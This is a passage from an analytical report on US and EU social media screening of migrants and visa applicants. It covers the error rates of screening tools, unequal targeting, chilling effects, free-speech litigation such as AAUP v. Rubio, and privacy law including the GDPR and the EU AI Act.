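The published evaluations contain no error rates by language or dialect. USCIS observed in 2016 that refugees often posted in languages other than English, and its draft guidance lists dialect first among the difficulties, but the agency gave no figures for either. If the redacted reviews contain such figures, the public can't see them. ICE also hasn't published anything about whether the rankings it bought from Giant Oak were valid or discriminatory, as the Brennan Center pointed out in 2019.

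In a useful test, fluent readers would judge a random sample of real applicants' accounts with the whole page visible, and the agency would count the software's errors separately for each language. This would measure false flags well but hardly measure missed threats. In the visa example, the 10 missed threats are among almost 990,000 people the tool did not flag, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them.

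An agency could find out what the tool misses by running it on people it already knows to be dangerous from other evidence. USCIS did something close to this in 2016, when officers looked at the social media accounts of refugees who had been flagged in other checks and mostly found nothing.

DHS would need stronger internal oversight to run such tests reliably. In January 2025, its inspector general reported that the department lacked adequate processes to monitor whether its AI complied with privacy and civil rights requirements. The Brennan Center quotes this finding as a warning about social media tools, which is reasonable even though the review covered DHS's use of AI in general.

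### Unequal errors and unequal targeting

Monitoring can burden one group more than another if the software makes more mistakes about that group or if officials check more of its members. In the invented example below, both groups have 100,000 harmless applicants.

| | Share checked | False-flag rate | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| Group B, if the software reads its language badly | 10% | 3% | 300 |
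| Group B, if officials check everyone in it | 100% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Group B, if both are true | 100% | 3% | 3,000 |

The effects of translation errors and unequal checking multiply, so members of Group B can be 30 times as likely as members of Group A to be falsely flagged. A better translation program would reduce Group B's false flags from 3,000 to 1,000, but that would still be ten times as many as Group A's. Only changing whom officials check would close the remaining gap.

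The evidence that officials have targeted particular groups is stronger than the evidence on error rates. The early pilots focused on refugees from Syria and Iraq. According to The Daily Beast, the Obama administration also added social media checks to a programme that scrutinised people from majority-Muslim countries. Internal USCIS notes from about 2017 describe extra screening for groups of refugees and asylum seekers that the US government had assessed as higher risk.

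Choosing groups by risk is not necessarily discriminatory. An agency with few analysts should look hardest where it expects the most danger, and having lived through a war in which armed groups recruit widely is relevant to that risk. But nationality and religion are very weak clues to who is dangerous when almost nobody in any group is.

A 2018 draft report by CBP, later leaked, shows how officials can overlook how rare attackers are. The agency studied 29 people who had carried out attacks in the United States since September 2001, and found that most were young, Muslim and male. It had chosen only attacks that it attributed to Sunni Islamist militancy, so the finding about religion was inevitable. CBP nevertheless suggested using these characteristics to identify "at-risk persons" and to evaluate them continuously after they arrived. The Brennan Center notes that the State Department issued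 more than 900,000 visas to people from Muslim-majority countries in the 2018 fiscal year. Even if all 29 attackers had been among those people, they would have made up about one in 31,000. The Brennan Center describes the proposal as an idea that the administration was considering.

Targeting a group can also produce results that appear to justify the targeting. If analysts read only Syrians' accounts, every suspicious post they find will come from a Syrian, and the results will make Syrians look unusually suspicious. To avoid this, an agency would have to check a random sample of everyone else's accounts and compare the rates of suspicious posts.

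Since 2019 nearly all visa applicants, whatever their nationality, have had to supply their account names, which on its face is fairer than singling out refugees from two countries. Muslim Advocates (2018), a civil rights group, argued before the rule took effect that including more people merely obscured the targeting of Muslims, and cited Donald Trump's campaign promises of a "Muslim ban" and a "Muslim registry". Those promises are good evidence of a motive, but they don't establish how consular officers have since used the answers.

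The critics are right that asking everyone the same question can hide unequal treatment. Officers can't read every account listed on USCIS's forms, so they must choose which ones to open, and the agency's Vetting Center already gives priority to certain nationalities. An officer may therefore read through ten years of one applicant's posts but not open another's accounts at all. To see whether this happens, outsiders would need to know how many accounts officers open and how many people they refuse, by nationality. A member of the public who commented on USCIS's plan asked for regular outside audits of its effects on national, ethnic and religious groups, which would be a good way to get those figures.

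Officials may also treat people unequally because of the opinions people post. This is separate from unequal error, because an officer can understand a political post correctly and still hold it against its author.

### What human review can correct

Agencies usually answer these objections by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Human review can correct many errors. In the 2016 pilot, officers were better than the DARPA tool at finding the right accounts, and someone who reads Arabic could have quickly corrected Instagram's translation.

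USCIS's 2017 draft guidance describes a fairly careful procedure. A fraud officer who finds a worrying post must explain how they found the account and why it seems to belong to the applicant, and attach screenshots. A second officer then decides whether the post matters to the case. Before using the post in a decision, the officer must let the applicant respond, and should consider credible testimony that it was a joke or that someone else wrote it. Social media should generally not be the sole basis for the decision.

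That last rule gives applicants less protection than it seems to. An officer who has seen an alarming post may give more weight to a small discrepancy in the applicant's travel dates, then refuse the application and cite only the dates, even though the officer would have approved it without seeing the post.

How well review works depends on the reviewers' error rate. In the visa example, they receive 90 real threats and 9,999 harmless people. If they confirm 80% of the threats and clear 95% of the harmless people, they will confirm 72 threats and about 500 harmless people, so about seven in eight of the people they act against will be harmless. If they clear 99% of the harmless people, they will wrongly confirm about 100. This is far better than acting on the raw flags, but it requires very good judgement.

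The pilots give some reason to doubt that reviewers can reach that standard. USCIS reported that even when officers had the right account, they found it hard to establish "with any level of certainty" whether the information was authentic and what its social context was. The agency also warned that mass screening took staff away from the more targeted vetting they were trained to do. An hour spent examining a suspicious document may improve security more than an hour spent reading the posts of 12 strangers.

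Human review is also likely to be weakest in the languages the software handles worst. If a tool handles Tigrinya badly, the agency probably has few officers who read it. A reviewer who depends on the tool's translation will repeat its mistake, and the file will then contain two opinions that look independent but rest on the same faulty translation. Sending such cases to fluent readers would correct much of the unequal error if the agency hired enough of them.

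Review would do much less about unequal targeting, because even a perfect reviewer sees only the people officials have already selected. Suppose two groups are the same size, and officials check everyone in Group B but only a tenth of Group A. The reviewer may clear every harmless person who was checked, but ten times as many people in Group B will have had to wait for the result.

Agencies could test their reviewers by recording how often they reject a flag. In a search for rare threats, careful reviewers should reject nearly all flags, about 99% in the visa example. A very low rejection rate would mean either that someone had already filtered the cases very well or that the reviewers were approving whatever reached them. Andre Watson, the ICE official who signed the letters referring campus protesters to the State Department, testified that he had never declined to refer a case. His analysts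 had already set aside most of the names on their list, so his record alone doesn't prove he was careless. But when a State Department official found that the file on Rümeysa Öztürk contained no evidence of antisemitic activity or support for terrorism, the department still revoked her visa the same day.

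## Does the monitoring silence people, and may a government act on lawful opinions?

Noncitizens who fear that officials will hold an opinion against them may delete old posts or stay away from a protest, even if no officer ever looks at their accounts. This is called a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or association because they fear being watched or punished. It is hard to measure because there is no record of the posts people decided not to write. Most of the evidence comes from people's own accounts of what they gave up, many of them given in lawsuits against the government.

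### What union members reported

The largest set of figures comes from the case that the United Auto Workers (UAW) brought with the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). The unions asked members whether they had heard of the monitoring and whether they had changed what they did online. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) summarises the results before disputing them.

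| | UAW | CWA | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who answered | More than 1,000 | 223 | 1,655 |
| Had already heard of the monitoring | 770 | 126 | 1,008 |
| Of those, changed their social media activity | 471 (61%) | 41 (33%) | 332 (33%) |
| Noncitizens counted | 257 | 9 | 54 |
| Of those, changed their social media activity | 217 (84%) | 4 (44%) | 43 (80%) |

The 44% for CWA's noncitizens is four people out of nine, too few to support any conclusion. The percentages in the third row exclude members who had never heard of the monitoring. Among everyone who answered, about 20% in AFT and 18% in CWA reported a change.

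Most of the noncitizens belonged to the UAW, and 222 of those 257 members held student or exchange visas. The results therefore describe graduate students and researchers much better than asylum seekers or farm workers.

People who have changed their behaviour are probably more willing to answer a survey about it. Suppose a union writes to 1,000 noncitizen members, of whom 300 have deleted posts or gone quiet. If half of those 300 reply but only 5% of the other 700 do, the union will hear from 150 people who changed and 35 who didn't. It will report that 81% changed their behaviour, although the true share is 30%. The published figures may be much closer to the truth, but readers can't rule out an error this large from those figures alone. The bias could also run the other way if the most frightened members did not want to tell anyone their immigration status.

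More than half of the UAW members who changed their activity, 254 of 471, were US citizens. The government's lawyers took this as a sign that people had misunderstood the survey, which described monitoring of noncitizens. Some probably had, but 270 of the 332 AFT members who changed their activity said they feared scrutiny of themselves or of relatives, colleagues and classmates. Of those 270, 122 had international students in mind. A citizen who stops commenting on a Turkish colleague's page because of such a fear has not misunderstood the survey.

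The unions wanted the survey to support their case, so it did not have to be representative, because each union needs only one member with a genuine injury. The survey is decent evidence that some people held back their opinions, mostly criticism of the Trump administration, criticism of Israel and support for Palestinians, but poor evidence of how many noncitizens across the country have done the same.

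### Sworn testimony and agreed facts

Court testimony comes from a few witnesses chosen by lawyers, but the other side can question them. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, the Boston case over the campus arrests, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) sued together with the Middle East Studies Association. One of their witnesses was Nadje Al-Ali, a Brown University professor and permanent resident who had written about Palestine for years and had helped students negotiate with the university. According to AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026), she stopped attending protests and signing open letters, changed her travel plans, turned down a public leadership role and gave up some research projects. Two other professors testified that they had cut back on public writing and protest, and Judge William Young believed all three witnesses.

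MESA also expected its year-end membership to be about 10% lower than planned, and noncitizen members withdrew from its annual meeting. Fear of arrest probably explains at least some of this, though people also skip conferences because of cost or the usual inconvenience of travel.

The government pointed to Brian Shuve, a member whom officials had left alone. AAUP replied that Shuve had been afraid too, and that he had become a citizen by the time he gave evidence. His experience shows that the government did not pursue everyone, which nobody disputed, but a person can reasonably fear even a small chance of detention.

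The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026) lists the facts that both sides agreed on in a case brought by Stanford's student newspaper. One noncitizen quit the newspaper. Others asked it to take down their articles, and one held back a story about a vigil at which Jewish and Palestinian families mourned the dead in Gaza. A student known as Jane Doe, whom the Canary Mission website had profiled, shut down her main social media account and stopped going to protests.

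Nearly all these people feared arrest, deportation or the loss of a visa. The evidence doesn't show how they would have behaved if officials had read their posts and done nothing. The surveys can't separate the effect of the monitoring from that of the arrests either, because the unions asked about the monitoring after the arrests had been widely reported.

A 2016 study of Wikipedia comes closer to testing the effect of being watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used keywords that DHS had listed for monitoring social media to choose 48 articles on subjects connected with terrorism. Fewer people read them after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Nobody had threatened to arrest Wikipedia's readers, so knowing about the surveillance may have been enough to deter some of them. But the study covered readers in general, not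 migrants, and reading an article exposes people less than posting an opinion under their own name.

A better study of migrants would compare what noncitizens and citizens at the same universities posted before and after each announcement. Researchers would have to identify the noncitizens and collect their posts, which is what the subjects fear.

### Whose speech the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment forbids the US government to restrict freedom of speech. Its text does not mention citizenship, but its protection depends heavily on where a person is. Ahmad Khalil, the fictional Jordanian student with the funeral photograph, could invoke the amendment if officials revoked his visa because he had criticised Israel. His sister in Amman probably could not invoke it if a consular officer refused her a visa for posting the same words. Americans who wanted to hear her speak might be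 able to sue, but their case would be weak.

The main charge against the government is viewpoint discrimination, treating people worse because of the opinion they express. Officials may act on many things they find online, such as posts showing that a student lied on his visa form or threatened a classmate. They may also deport students who break the law by occupying a library, provided they treat them alike whatever their banners say. If they deport only those with pro-Palestinian banners, they are punishing an opinion. Courts presume that such treatment is unconstitutional and apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and is restricting no more speech than necessary.

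In immigration law, Congress has expressly allowed the government to act on some lawful opinions. The 1990 foreign-policy provision that Rubio used against Mahmoud Khalil and other permanent residents exempts lawful beliefs, statements and associations. But the Secretary of State can override the exemption by personally finding that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake. The government can fairly claim that it followed the statute. Its opponents reply that the Constitution forbids such action even if Congress has authorised it.

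Both sides rely on old Supreme Court decisions.

| Case | What the Court decided | Who relies on it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Turner v. Williams* (1904) | The government could keep out a foreign anarchist | Government | The Court had not yet developed modern free-speech law, and Turner had not been admitted |
| *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) | The government could not deport Harry Bridges, an Australian union organiser, over alleged Communist links | Plaintiffs | The Court affirmed that foreigners living in the country have freedom of speech, but decided the case by reading the deportation law narrowly |
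| *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952) | The government could deport people for having belonged to the Communist Party | Government | At the time, the First Amendment did not protect citizens' membership either |
| *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) | Courts would not look behind the refusal of a visa to a Belgian Marxist if the official reason was "facially legitimate and bona fide" | Government | Mandel was abroad, and the people asserting a right were Americans who had invited him |
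| *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999) | People who were deportable for other reasons generally could not object that officials had singled them out for their politics | Government | It does not settle what happens when speech is the reason for deportation |

None of these decisions directly settles whether the government may deport a lawful resident today for a lawful opinion. The plaintiffs have the better argument, mainly for a practical reason Justice Frank Murphy gave in the Bridges case. If the government can deport a foreigner for a speech it couldn't jail him for, his freedom to speak protects him very little.

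The government replied in the Stanford case that noncitizens' rights lie on an "ascending scale", so that someone on a temporary visa has less protection than a citizen. The idea has some appeal, since a two-week visitor has a weaker tie to the country than a resident of 20 years. The government cited a 2011 ruling that people on temporary visas may not donate to election campaigns, but the judges in that case distinguished giving money to candidates from speaking about public issues. The government cited no case that applied the scale to the free-speech rights of people lawfully in the country.

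### *AAUP v. Rubio*

In September 2025, Young ruled that officials had deliberately targeted noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech to frighten others into silence. He found this proved by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil cases usually require. He relied partly on how officials had used terms such as "antisemitism". AAUP cites testimony by John Armstrong, the senior consular official who approved revoking Rümeysa Öztürk's visa. Armstrong had received no formal guidance on what counted as antisemitism. He thought that denouncing Zionism, calling Israel an apartheid state or urging a university to sell its Israeli investments could each be grounds for deportation.

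At a campaign event in May 2024, Donald Trump promised to expel foreign students who protested and predicted, "As soon as they hear that, they're going to behave." The officials who prepared the cases knew that their legal basis was uncertain. In his memo on the Georgetown researcher Badar Khan Suri, Armstrong warned that courts would probably scrutinize the decision because it relied on public statements by an academic.

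Young ruled on the remedy on 22 January 2026. He cancelled the policy and declared that it violated the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to act lawfully and explain their decisions. He also created what he called a "remedial sanction", which would let members of the two associations challenge retaliatory changes to their immigration status.

The associations' accounts of this ruling differ. AAUP's news item *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* said the court had ordered the administration to stop arresting and deporting the associations' members for their advocacy. But in their appeal brief, which is more reliable, the associations acknowledge that Young refused the injunction they wanted. An injunction is a direct order to stop, and officials who disobey one risk being held in contempt of court.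 The associations argue that they need one because the government denies ever having had a policy, and so may think the cancellation changes nothing.

Both sides appealed in February 2026. On 7 April the federal appeals court in Boston suspended the sanction while it considers the case, and the associations did not object. The ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio* still listed the appeal as active in August.

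According to the associations, the government does not dispute Young's findings of fact on appeal. It argues that the associations' members' fears are subjective, that courts have no jurisdiction, and that the First Amendment does not protect noncitizens from deportation for their political views. If some protection applies because citizens are affected too, the government wants judges to use the lenient *Mandel* test, and it says the deportations pass that test because a statute supports them.

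Even if the associations win outright, officials could keep reading posts, because the case is about arresting people, revoking their visas and deporting them for what they say.

### The Stanford newspaper's case

On 28 August 2026 a second court went further than Young in one respect by ruling on the immigration statutes themselves. Judge Noël Wise declared that the government may not use the foreign-policy provision to deport people for protected speech, or use its general power to revoke visas for that purpose.

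At trial, the government conceded that both provisions, as the newspaper was challenging them, discriminate by viewpoint and content. It argued mainly that strict scrutiny was the wrong test and made little effort to show that the provisions could pass it. Wise held that the foreign-policy provision limits who makes the decision but not which opinions can trigger it. She added that Congress has given the government other ways to remove terrorists, spies and dangerous criminals without punishing anyone for their opinions.

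The government also said it was countering support for terrorism and antisemitism, which are serious aims. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban speech that people coordinate with terrorist groups, but confirmed that people may independently speak and write in support of those groups. Much of what officials held against the students was even less connected to terrorism than such independent support.

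Wise also found both powers too vague, because noncitizens can't tell which opinions are safe to express. Rubio had described his approach as "a little bit of common sense" and said nobody would lose a visa for complaining about paper straws. When Wise asked the government's lawyer for an example of lawful speech that might lead to deportation, he suggested commenting on a peace deal under negotiation abroad, which a student journalist covering foreign affairs could hardly avoid.

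Early in the Boston case, Young had dismissed a vagueness claim. He thought the constitutional requirement of clarity did not apply to an unwritten policy, according to Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a Columbia University project that tracks free-speech rulings. Wise was examining written laws, so the two rulings are compatible.

Wise's reasoning about the evidence is weaker on one point. When the government pointed out that it had taken far fewer such actions over the past year, she replied that campuses had gone silent, so there was little speech left to punish. That may well be true of some universities, but the agreed facts concern one newspaper and one student, so they can't establish that protest has stopped everywhere. Her ruling did not depend on this claim, because the earlier arrests and officials' continuing threats gave the plaintiffs good reason to be afraid.

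Wise did not issue an injunction either. Congress allows only the Supreme Court to issue broad orders against the deportation provisions. She considered the declaration sufficient for visa revocations, and a narrower order might have required Jane Doe to reveal her name to the government.

### When fear of being watched counts as an injury

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has "standing", which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who has stopped speaking because they are afraid may qualify, but the fear must be reasonable, and courts have not always agreed on how much proof of danger to require.

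The hardest precedent for critics of monitoring to overcome is *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which political activists sued over the US Army's files on civilian protest. The Army had gathered much of its information from newspapers and public meetings. The Supreme Court held that to sue, the activists had to show a specific harm or a real threat of one, and that unease about the files' existence was not enough.

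Later decisions have made it easier to sue when the government might punish the speaker. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) allows people to sue before they are prosecuted if the threat of prosecution is credible. In 2026 the Court reaffirmed in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that an objectively reasonable fear can be an injury in itself. Al-Ali and Jane Doe fit this line of cases well because they had said the same sorts of things as people the government had arrested.

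The UAW and two other unions filed their case in New York on 16 October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In their complaint, they describe a single programme that searches millions of people's posts for opinions the government dislikes, then threatens or punishes the people who wrote them. They accuse the government of viewpoint discrimination and coercive threats, and of violating the rights to associate, to remain anonymous and to receive information. They want the court to stop the programme and make the government delete its records.

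In its motion to dismiss, filed on 27 March 2026, the government argued that there is no such programme, only "an assortment of statements and actions" by several agencies that use different tools for different purposes. It did not argue that such a programme would be constitutional. It pointed out that the unions had not identified anyone who had lost an immigration benefit because of USCIS's checks. It also cited the Boston findings to show that officials had not used surveillance technology to find the three permanent residents in the complaint.

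Parts of this are persuasive, and the Boston evidence points to activists' lists more than to software. But the government's lawyers did not explain what "continuous vetting" of visa holders involves, saying only that a news report was incorrect to claim that officials would review all visa holders' social media accounts.

The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York then went through the 23 anonymous members whom the unions had described. Twenty-one were not applying for a visa or an immigration benefit, so the government considered their fear too remote, arguing that officials check social media only when someone applies. The other two were permanent residents with pending applications, but the government argued that they had no reason to expect a refusal.

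This would leave very few people able to challenge the monitoring. Applicants could not sue until they were refused, and even then they may never learn that a post was the reason. Yet a graduate student whose visa expires in two years has to decide now what to post, because an officer can read it when she renews. The Öztürk case is also a problem for the government, since officials revoked her visa when she wasn't applying for anything. The unions still need to connect their members' fear to particular agencies, as the Supreme Court required in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about officials' pressure on social media companies. This is probably the greatest weakness of their suit, because it treats so many activities as one programme.

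In April the unions urged the judge not to dismiss the case. Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2026) reports that in early May they also pointed him to a recent Supreme Court decision on standing, presumably *First Choice*. They filed a supplemented complaint on 14 May. The government filed its final arguments the same day, in the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), and the motion was then ready for a decision.

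Jurisdiction is another obstacle, along with standing. The government argues in both the Boston and New York cases that Congress has sent disputes over deportation to the immigration courts, with appeals courts reviewing their final orders. Appeals courts disagree about how far this reaches. In 2026 the Third Circuit accepted a version of the argument in Khalil's case. AAUP cites conflicting decisions from July, when the Second Circuit ruled against Mohsen Mahdawi and, two days later, the Fourth Circuit allowed similar claims by Khan Suri. The Second Circuit covers New York, so its decision could hurt the unions. They can answer that a union can't be deported, and that an immigration court can't hear a complaint from people who have stopped speaking and are not facing deportation.

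### Reading what anyone can read

The best argument for the monitoring itself is that the posts are public. A consular officer who reads an applicant's open Instagram page learns nothing that a neighbour couldn't. The government also has broad power to decide which foreigners to admit, and it could hardly use that power sensibly without looking into who they are. It would fail at a basic duty if it had to ignore a public threat because the threat was speech.

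This is a good defence of reading posts, but it doesn't justify every use of them, and it depends on how officials choose what to read. A contractor who sorts posts about ICE by how negative they are is looking for opinions, and so is a USCIS officer who searches for anti-American views, but an officer who checks whether an applicant really works at a hospital is not. If officials open an account only because its owner criticised the government, the unequal treatment begins before anyone makes a decision. The *Laird* ruling may prevent people from suing at that stage, but it did not declare such surveillance constitutional.

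The visa form raises a different problem because it makes applicants reveal which accounts are theirs, and that information isn't public. An Iranian film-maker may post under a false name so that her government can't find her. Anyone can read her posts, but her connection to them is secret until she fills in the form.

Doc Society and the International Documentary Association, two organisations that support documentary film-makers, sued over that requirement in December 2019 (*Doc Society v. Rubio*). They argued that the form made foreign film-makers censor themselves or avoid the United States. A federal judge in Washington dismissed the case in August 2023, deferring to the government's authority over who may enter, and the organisations appealed.

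Their case is harder than Al-Ali's because most of the people who fill in the form are abroad, where they have little or no claim to First Amendment protection. The organisations therefore also relied on their own right, as Americans or groups working in America, to hear from and meet foreign colleagues. A similar argument failed in *Mandel*. Some lower courts in the 1980s ruled that the government may not refuse a visa solely because of the applicant's politics, but higher courts set aside two of the decisions AAUP cites for this, without settling the point.

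## What privacy and procedural rights do the people monitored have?

Privacy law limits what officials may collect and keep, even if they never penalize anyone for an opinion. Procedural rules determine whether a person finds out that an officer used a post, and whether they can respond. A Jordanian student in Ohio, his sister in Amman and a Syrian asylum seeker in Rotterdam could all post the same photograph and have very different rights over it.

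### Does making a post public end the claim to privacy?

Doug Gilmer, a former agent of ICE's investigative branch, told CALO News that anything people post publicly is "fair game". That is a reasonable argument for letting officers read public pages.

People often misjudge how public a post is. Mahoney and colleagues cite research in which many chatroom users thought of the rooms as private, although anyone could enter. They also describe four features of online spaces identified by the researcher danah boyd: posts last, anyone can search for them or copy them, and the writer can't see who is reading. A woman who asks a Facebook group of 3,000 Eritreans whether a lawyer is any good is writing for the group, and she has no way of knowing that an official has joined.

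Several posts together can also identify a writer whom no single post would identify. Suppose an anonymous account criticises the Iranian government from a city of a million people. One post shows that the writer comes from Iran, as does one resident in 50. Another mentions a night shift on a hospital ward, and one resident in 100 is a nurse. A third complains about a tram stop that serves one resident in 200. If these traits are independent, only about one resident would be expected to have all three.

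1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/200 = 1

If the three facts are independent, about one person fits all three. But nurses often live near the hospital, so the facts may not be independent, and the true number might be five or ten. An officer with access to employment records could check that many people in a morning.

Judges in the US and Europe have recognised that compiling public information can affect privacy. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that people have a privacy interest in their FBI criminal records, even though much of the information was already public in courthouses around the country, because compiling it made it far easier to find. In a 2012 case on GPS tracking, which the Brennan Center quotes, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned of the government's "unrestrained power to assemble data that reveals private aspects of identity". The European Court of Human Rights went further in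 *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), holding that even public information can fall under the right to private life once the authorities systematically collect it and keep it on file, especially if it concerns someone's distant past.

It seems right that a person who publishes a photograph gives up most of the claim to keep it from officials, but does not thereby accept a file containing ten years of photographs, the names of everyone in them and a note of which mosque is in the background. Gilmer's argument is a good defence of officials looking at someone's page, but a much weaker defence of compiling such a file.

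### Privacy law in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the people" against unreasonable searches, and officers usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. But under *Katz v. United States* (1967), the amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. Reading a public Instagram page is almost certainly not a search, so an officer needs neither a warrant nor suspicion of wrongdoing.

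The Supreme Court has been stricter about location records. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the Court decided in 2018 that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court applied the same principle to a few hours of records from Google. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid.

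Years of posts often reveal as much as a few hours of movements. But Okello Chatrie hadn't published the location his phone sent to Google, while a student who tags a photograph with a place has shown it to everyone. The ruling matters more for Webloc, the phone-location tool that ICE has bought, than for public posts. Agencies have argued that they don't need a warrant for data they can buy on the open market. *Chatrie* concerned records that police obtained from Google, so it probably doesn't settle that argument.

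The Fourth Amendment may not help a migrant much, even one with a good claim. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to apply the amendment to a search of a Mexican man's homes in Mexico, so visa applicants abroad can hardly rely on it. People who live in the United States generally can, but in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Court decided that immigration judges may usually consider evidence that immigration officers obtained unlawfully, though it left room for an exception in the worst cases.

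Officials can also demand account information that isn't public. CALO News describes a naturalised citizen who emailed a DHS lawyer to ask for "common sense and decency" in an Afghan refugee's case. Within hours, according to his lawsuit, DHS had sent Google a subpoena for information about his account. Agents questioned him at home two and a half weeks later. DHS dropped the subpoena after the American Civil Liberties Union sued. Before a judge could rule, it also dropped a subpoena aimed at a Facebook group that documented ICE's activity in Pennsylvania. Withdrawing a subpoena protects the person who sued, but it avoids a ruling on whether the practice is legal, which could also protect people who can't find a lawyer.

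The main US law on government files is the Privacy Act of 1974, which protects only citizens and permanent residents. It lets them see and correct records about themselves and sue over some violations. It also restricts records of how they exercise First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. Congress had records such as files of political posts in mind. Ahmad Khalil, the fictional student with the funeral photograph, has no rights under the Act. An American friend who commented on the photograph does, but those rights may be limited because DHS has exempted many law-enforcement files from parts of the Act.

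Congress extended some of these rights to citizens of certain countries, mostly in the EU, through the Judicial Redress Act of 2015. The law covers records transferred from those countries for criminal investigations, so it would seldom cover a post that a US officer found online. DHS also adopted a policy in 2007 that gave foreigners the right to access their records, but withdrew that right in 2017 after an executive order.

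Agencies must publish a notice for each system of records they keep about people the Act protects. In July 2025, DHS updated the notice for ICE's intelligence records to clarify what the agency's offices collect and keep, according to PolicyRisk's *DHS Refines ICE Intelligence Records Privacy Notice* (2025). A person can learn from such a notice which kinds of records exist, but not whether ICE has one about her. To find out, she can file a freedom-of-information request, which is open to people of any nationality, though agencies may withhold material that would reveal their investigations or techniques.

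DHS keeps a person's main immigration file until 100 years after their birth, then transfers it to the National Archives. The rules for general monitoring of events are stricter. CALO News reports that a 2019 CBP memo barred agents doing this work from storing personal identifiers or speech protected by the First Amendment. CBP should therefore not keep an angry post it finds while monitoring for trouble near a border crossing, but DHS may keep the post even after its author dies if an officer adds it to an immigration file.

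### Privacy law in the European Union

Under EU law, a post with someone's name on it is still personal data after they publish it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whatever their nationality, and national visa and asylum offices generally must follow it. Police investigating crimes follow a separate directive, and EU agencies follow the regulation that the European Data Protection Supervisor applied when it stopped the European Asylum Support Office's monitoring.

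An immigration office needs a legal basis before it collects posts. It may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and must delete the data when that need ends. Germany's Federal Administrative Court applied a similar requirement in February 2023, when it ruled that the asylum office had acted unlawfully by searching an Afghan woman's phone before trying less intrusive ways to check her identity. A phone is far more private than a public profile, but an office that looks at every applicant's Facebook page should also be able to explain why it needs to.

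The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, which includes political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Authorities may not process such data unless an exception applies, and one exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EU's Court of Justice has read this exception narrowly, so it does not cover everything people post on social media. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that users manifestly make data public only if they have deliberately chosen, with full knowledge, to show it to an unlimited number of people. In 2024 it held that although the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, obtained elsewhere, for advertising.

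If a European asylum office found Ahmad's photograph, the banner would reveal his religion. If his page was open only because he had never looked at the settings, he had not clearly chosen to make his religion public. The forty people who left condolences, some presumably with prayers, had no say in his settings. It would also be hard to say that someone freely made a profile public if they opened it because a government told them to, as the US State Department does. Even where the exception applies, it lifts only the extra protection for sensitive data, so the office still needs a legal basis and a purpose.

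People also have a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Governments can make exceptions by law if they add safeguards, but offices more often avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a red or green result for a visa applicant might count as the decision if officers nearly always follow it, but how courts would apply the ruling to an immigration office is still uncertain.

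### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the software itself. It bans a few uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk". Authorities may use a high-risk system if they and its supplier meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Four high-risk uses concern migration: detecting lies, assessing the risk a person poses, helping to examine applications for visas, residence or asylum, and detecting or identifying people.

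None of the four mentions social media. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which may still change, set the main test for risk assessment as whether the software produces a score, category or flag for an individual. The table applies the Commission's reasoning to social media, for which the guidelines give few direct examples.

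| What the software does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Ranks migrants by general trustworthiness, using their online activity over time | Possibly banned as "social scoring" |
| Flags a named visa applicant as a security risk because of posts | High-risk |
| Compares an asylum seeker's posts with their story and marks contradictions that affect credibility | High-risk |
| Applies a group's overstay rate to a named traveller | High-risk |
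| Translates posts without assessing them | Probably exempt as preparatory work |
| Forecasts arrivals from totals that identify nobody | Outside the high-risk rules |

An authority can't avoid the high-risk rules just by having a person make the final decision or by splitting the work into parts that look harmless. If one program calculates overstay rates by route and a simple set of rules then applies them to named travellers, the Commission treats the two as one high-risk system.

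The distinction between data about individuals and aggregate data is sensible, but it would not have restricted EASO's reports. EASO's analysts read and translated the posts themselves, so there may have been no AI to regulate. A modern version that produced only weekly trends would probably also fall outside the high-risk rules, although such reports can still harm people they don't name.

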